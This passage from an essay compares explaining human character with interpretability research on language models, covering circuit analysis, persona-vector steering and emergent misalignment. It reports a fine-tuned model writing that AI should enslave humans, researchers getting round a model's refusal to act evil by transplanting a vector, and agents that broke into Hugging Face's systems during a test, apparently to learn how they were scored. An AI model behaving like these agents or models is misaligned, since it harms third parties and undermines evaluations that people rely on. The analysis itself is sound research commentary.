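Another of his experiments shows how ablation can mislead. He found 12 neurons that seemed to help a small model choose the right capital city. Setting them to zero reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27 per cent, while doing the same to random neurons had almost no effect. But when he replaced their activations with those from questions about other capitals, almost nothing changed. The neurons had nearly the same activations whatever the question, so they couldn't have carried much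 information about which capital was right. Similarly, brain damage that changes someone's conduct may show that a region matters without showing what it represents.

### Different settings, different circuits

Large networks have far too many possible circuits to test them all, so researchers use automated tools. Researchers must choose how the tool switches parts off, how it scores a circuit and how large a circuit may be. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, measured how much these choices matter. He applied one tool to GPT-2 small, an early language model, as it completed sentences like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", where the right answer is "Mary".

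He tried 15,840 combinations of settings, using only options from other researchers' published work, and 7,561 produced a usable circuit. A fixed rule then turned each circuit into a short statement about where in the network the behaviour came from and how widely the circuit was spread. The statements from two randomly chosen combinations differed 73 per cent of the time. The most common statement attributed the behaviour to a widely spread circuit in the early layers, and the next most common to a small circuit in the late layers.

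The rate of disagreement fell only to 59 per cent when circuits were scored by an agreed method. When Mahale compared only circuits of the same size, and only by whether they were mainly in the early, middle or late layers, 27 per cent of pairs still disagreed. The circuits were more consistent than random ones of the same size, so the tool was detecting something. He studied one model and one task, and doesn't know whether larger models would give similar results.

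The network's weights were the same throughout, so these disagreements can't show that different networks do the task in different ways. GPT-2 small may contain several circuits that can each do the task, and the tool may find different ones under different settings. Or some settings may pick out parts that hardly matter. We would have a similar difficulty if two laboratories used different methods and reported different realisers for the same human trait.

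To find out whether a behaviour is multiply realised, researchers could train many networks to behave alike and analyse them all with the same settings. If the circuits differed more between networks than they do when the analysis settings are changed for a single network, the extra variation would probably come from the networks themselves. They would then have to intervene on each circuit to check that its network normally relies on it.

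### Whether any algorithm fits any network

Trained networks are usually messier than the one that compares pairs, because a variable may be spread across hundreds of units that each also contribute to other variables. Researchers therefore convert the activations into new coordinates before looking for the variable, as one might rotate a map's grid to line it up with the streets. Most use only *linear* transformations, such as rotations, but the definition of causal abstraction also allows nonlinear ones.

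*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proved that, given a few assumptions, any algorithm for a task fits any network that can do the task if any reversible translation is allowed. The main assumptions are that every layer keeps all the information about the input and has, for each possible answer, a state that would produce it, and that the network is large enough for the algorithm to fit into it. A sufficiently complicated translation can then do the computation that we wanted to attribute to the network. It can work out the input from a layer's activations, calculate the values of the algorithm's variables, and label the activations accordingly. After a swap, it can choose a state that makes the rest of the network give the answer the algorithm requires.

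Flexible translations fitted even where the proof didn't apply. Sutter and colleagues used them to fit an algorithm for the task with Mary and John perfectly to untrained language models, which had random weights and couldn't do the task. With linear translations, they got close to a perfect fit only in a fully trained model. But proving that a translation exists doesn't provide a way to find it, and for one algorithm, the translations they trained did no better than chance.

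This result does not clearly support the claim that one neural state can realise many traits. If we allow arbitrary translations, perhaps we could "find" a dread of humiliation in the brain of a man who would laugh off any insult. That would teach us nothing about him, because the translation would fit other men just as well.

Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem. They are even willing to say that, in a minimal sense, a network implements every algorithm that fits it under some translation, because we could in principle use the translation to control the network. But they deny that every such algorithm explains the network well. We usually want to know what a system will do in new cases, and a translation contrived to fit the cases we have seen may be useless for that.

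In their example, a child correctly compares a pair of shapes with a pair of faces. If she does this by judging whether each pair matches, she should also be able to judge a pair of arrows, as long as she can tell up from down. A contrived description of her brain that fits only shapes and faces gives us no reason to expect this. They cite research in which variables found with linear translations helped predict which new versions of a task a language model would get right. But they don't claim that every code must be linear, since some small networks store sequences in a non-linear way.

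This is a good reply. It applies the same standard as we would to the claim that the benefactor is vain, which has to predict gifts he hasn't yet made. This standard rules out descriptions that fit only the cases used to construct them, but more than one description could remain, because two might predict new cases equally well.

### Levels and rivals

In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) criticise the search for the one true way to divide a network into parts. A common tool breaks activations down into simpler components, but it may find a few broad components or many narrow ones, depending on its settings. Researchers often regard this as a defect, but Williams and colleagues argue that mechanisms exist at many levels, and that the best level depends on whether we want to control a network's outputs, detect deception or understand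 how it generalises.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi, by contrast, argue that a network contains one underlying explanation of its behaviour, namely the steps by which it turns inputs into outputs. They call an account of the network faithful to the extent that it matches these steps layer by layer. An account that matches only the final outputs isn't faithful.

Pluralism is plausible when the descriptions concern different levels. We can describe the small network by its weights or say that it compares two pairs, and both descriptions can be true. But a behaviour can't arise mainly in the early layers and also mainly in the late ones, even if mechanisms have many levels. Méloux and colleagues fixed the purpose and type of explanation before counting the explanations, so the ones they found competed with each other. Similarly, "he killed because he dreaded humiliation" is compatible with a description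 of the man's neurons, but it may compete with "he killed because he was jealous".

### Persona vectors

The examples so far have been simple tasks. In *Persona Vectors*, Runjin Chen and colleagues (2025) looked inside language models for traits closer to character, such as sycophancy, the tendency to flatter people and agree with them. "Trait" here means a pattern in what a model writes, so calling a model sycophantic doesn't assume that it wants approval.

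Chen and colleagues had one language model write instructions that would encourage or discourage sycophancy, along with questions likely to bring it out. The model they were studying then answered the questions under both kinds of instruction. They averaged its activations at a given layer over the sycophantic answers and subtracted the average over the other answers:

persona vector = average activation with the trait − average activation without it

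In a layer with only two units, the average activations might be (3, 1) with the trait and (1, 2) without it, giving a persona vector of (2, −1). To steer the model towards sycophancy, a researcher adds a multiple of the vector to the layer's activations while the model writes. Adding half of it would raise the first activation by 1 and lower the second by 0.5. She can also monitor the model by measuring how far its activations point in the vector's direction. Chen and colleagues steered models towards sycophancy, "evil" and a tendency to make things up, and used another language model to score the answers.

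*What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (Zeng, Emami and Choi, 2026) cites a proof by Venkatesh and Kurapath that steering vectors aren't identifiable, meaning that a model's behaviour doesn't determine a unique vector. Suppose a layer has three units and the rest of the network ignores the third. Adding (2, −1, 0) to the layer would then have exactly the same effect on what the model writes as adding (2, −1, 5). So even when steering works perfectly, it may be wrong to call a vector *the* location of the trait.

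### Where steering works and where it fails

Zeng and colleagues tried to find persona vectors for 53 traits in two language models, Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b. A language model scored each trait from 0 to 100. They called a trait *natural* if its score was at least 70 without steering and rose by no more than 10 with it. A trait was *steerable* if its score started below 70 and rose by at least 10. It was *intractable* if its score started low and steering barely raised it, or if they couldn't produce a usable vector.

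All nine task-related traits, such as being resourceful and collaborative, were natural in both models. Most of the stylistic and personality traits were steerable in Qwen3-8B, but gpt-oss-20b was harder to steer. Of 17 traits that matter in a clinician, the same six were natural in both models, including empathy and trustworthiness. A psychologist who didn't know the results had judged all six desirable. Zeng and colleagues infer that a model's default behavior reflects the norms its developers trained it towards.

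A high starting score leaves less room to rise, so we shouldn't conclude that natural traits have no direction in the network. A better test would be to subtract the empathy vector and see whether the model became less empathetic. Also, gpt-oss-20b, one of the two models under study, did the scoring, though on three traits its scores followed much the same pattern as another model's.

A trait can also be labelled "intractable" because of a limit of the method. When Zeng and colleagues told gpt-oss-20b to be evil, it refused to write the examples they needed to compute a vector. They then took a vector from a version of the model with further training and added it to the original, which produced evil answers, though it still sometimes refused in its written reasoning. Combining traits could also fail. In Qwen3-8B, steering towards two traits at once sometimes weakened both when both were steerable,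 but never when one was natural.

In *Persona Vectors in Games*, Sun and Zhang (2026) tested whether steering changes decisions as well as style. They computed an altruism vector for a language model, Qwen 2.5-7B, and had the model play games with imaginary money. In one game, it received $100 and could give any amount to another player. It gave $15 on average without steering and up to $55 with steering. When steered, it also mentioned kindness more often and "utility" less often in its reasons.

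Steering away from altruism was less reliable. A small push made the model slightly more selfish, but a stronger one made it offer more in two of the games. Sun and Zhang suggest that selfishness may not be the opposite of altruism inside the model. They also found that a vector for altruism had less effect on how generous the model predicted others would be than a separate vector made for that purpose.

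In a game where the other player had already betrayed the model's trust, steering the model towards forgiveness made its answers sound more forgiving, but it sent that player less money. Its answers described the small sum as a way to rebuild confidence slowly. A researcher who scored only the model's language would have thought that the steering had worked.

### What it would take to locate a trait

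Steering a model with a vector shows that the vector can change the model's behaviour, but not that it realises one of the model's traits. Alcohol makes many people talkative, but it doesn't explain why some people are talkative when sober. To claim that a vector realises a trait, a researcher should also show that the model's ordinary behaviour depends on it. For altruism, the model's activations should already point in the vector's direction when it behaves altruistically without steering, and removing that component should make it less altruistic without making it worse at everything else.

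The vector should also work in situations very different from those used to compute it. Sun and Zhang made some progress by computing the altruism vector from moral dilemmas and then testing it in games. But they defined altruistic responses as those that "emphasize benefiting other people", and someone who wants to impress might emphasise that too. They could try to separate altruism from a wish to impress by telling the model that nobody would ever learn what it gave. If it then gave much less, it would look more like the benefactor than like an altruist.

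Even a vector that passed these tests would not be the whole trait, because a trait is supposed to last and activations exist only while the model is processing a text. The lasting part would have to be in the weights, which determine in which situations the activations point towards altruism. A persona vector is like the benefactor's brain activity as he signs his pledge, and the weights are like the neural connections that make him sign whenever he has an audience.

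### Narrow training and broad changes in conduct

The best evidence that trait words can help predict what language models do comes from an unexpected effect of training. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Jan Betley and colleagues (2025) further trained the language model GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which someone asked for help with code and received code with security flaws, with no warning about them. They then asked it questions unrelated to programming. On eight questions they had selected, about a fifth of its answers were harmful or hostile. For example, it wrote that AI should enslave humans. The original model almost never gave such answers.

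A control experiment used the same flawed code but changed the requests, so that people asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a computer security class. The model then showed no such broad change. If we had described the training only by the code the model learned to write, we would have expected the same result both times. Describing the first set of examples as deceiving people and the second as helping them would at least have given us a reason to expect a difference.

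But Betley and colleagues hadn't predicted the effect, and it is easy to find a trait that fits a surprising result afterwards. Later studies provide better support. Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues (2025) produced similar changes by training models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous suggestions about sport. In a companion study, they computed a direction from one such model. Removing it also made models trained on other kinds of bad advice give fewer harmful answers. Researchers at OpenAI (2025) found an internal feature that was most active on text by or about morally dubious characters, and steering with it increased or reduced harmful answers.

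So several kinds of narrow training seem to change something that the models have in common, which helps explain why the effects are broad. This explanation requires only that one internal change makes many kinds of harmful answer more likely, not that a model bears anyone ill will. A person's trait usually involves wants and feelings as well, and none of these experiments tested for them. The change was also uneven, since most answers in the original study were still harmless, and it could be easy to undo. In the OpenAI study, a few hundred examples of good answers largely reversed it.

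A defender of neural explanation can also fairly appeal to this case. Once researchers have found the shared direction, they can state the generalisation by citing that direction instead of a trait. If many neural states realise one human trait, the defender needs those states to share something like this that a scientist can identify. However, the researchers found the direction by sorting answers into harmful and harmless ones, and without words like these they could not have said what the direction does.

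### What models say about themselves

If language models had traits like people's, their answers to a personality questionnaire should help us predict what they do. In *The Personality Illusion*, Pengrui Han and colleagues (2025) gave a range of models such questionnaires and then tested their behaviour, including how much risk they took and how readily they gave in to other people's opinions. The questionnaire scores became more stable after developers trained the models to follow instructions, but they didn't reliably predict behaviour. Telling a model to adopt a certain personality changed its questionnaire answers as expected, but changed its behaviour only a little or inconsistently.

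This is a good reason not to infer a model's traits from its self-descriptions, because a model has learned from text how a conscientious or agreeable person answers such questions and can produce those answers whether or not it behaves that way. It is a weaker reason to deny that models have any stable dispositions, since a disposition might show up in conduct but not in self-description. People, too, can be self-centred without thinking they are.

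A model's self-description does sometimes match its choices. In *Tell Me About Yourself* (2025), Betley and colleagues trained models to choose risky options, using examples that never described that preference. The models later described themselves as inclined to take risks. Training that changes a model's choices can evidently change its self-description too, while instructions may change only the self-description. To decide whether a model has a trait such as caution, researchers should therefore look for consistent choices across different tasks, as psychologists have to do with honesty in children.

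### Two motives for the same acts

Some language models work as agents, which can carry out actions such as running programs. In July 2026, a large group of OpenAI's agents broke into the computer systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while taking a test of their skills. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated and concluded in an August report that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the scoring program worked, rather than to steal the answers to the test.

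A "motive" here need only be a goal that makes sense of many actions together, as when we treat a chess program as trying to win. One episode can't establish a lasting trait, but the two goals lead us to expect different behavior. Agents that wanted the answers should have lost interest once they had them, while agents that wanted to understand the scoring should have kept looking.

A complete record of the agents' activations would explain how each command came about, but to decide between the motives, an investigator would still have to ask what the agents would have done if they had known the scoring rules from the start. She could find out by rerunning copies of the agents in a sealed simulation and giving them the rules. She can't run this test on the benefactor, because nobody can send him back to the same dinner and tell him that the other guests have already gone home.
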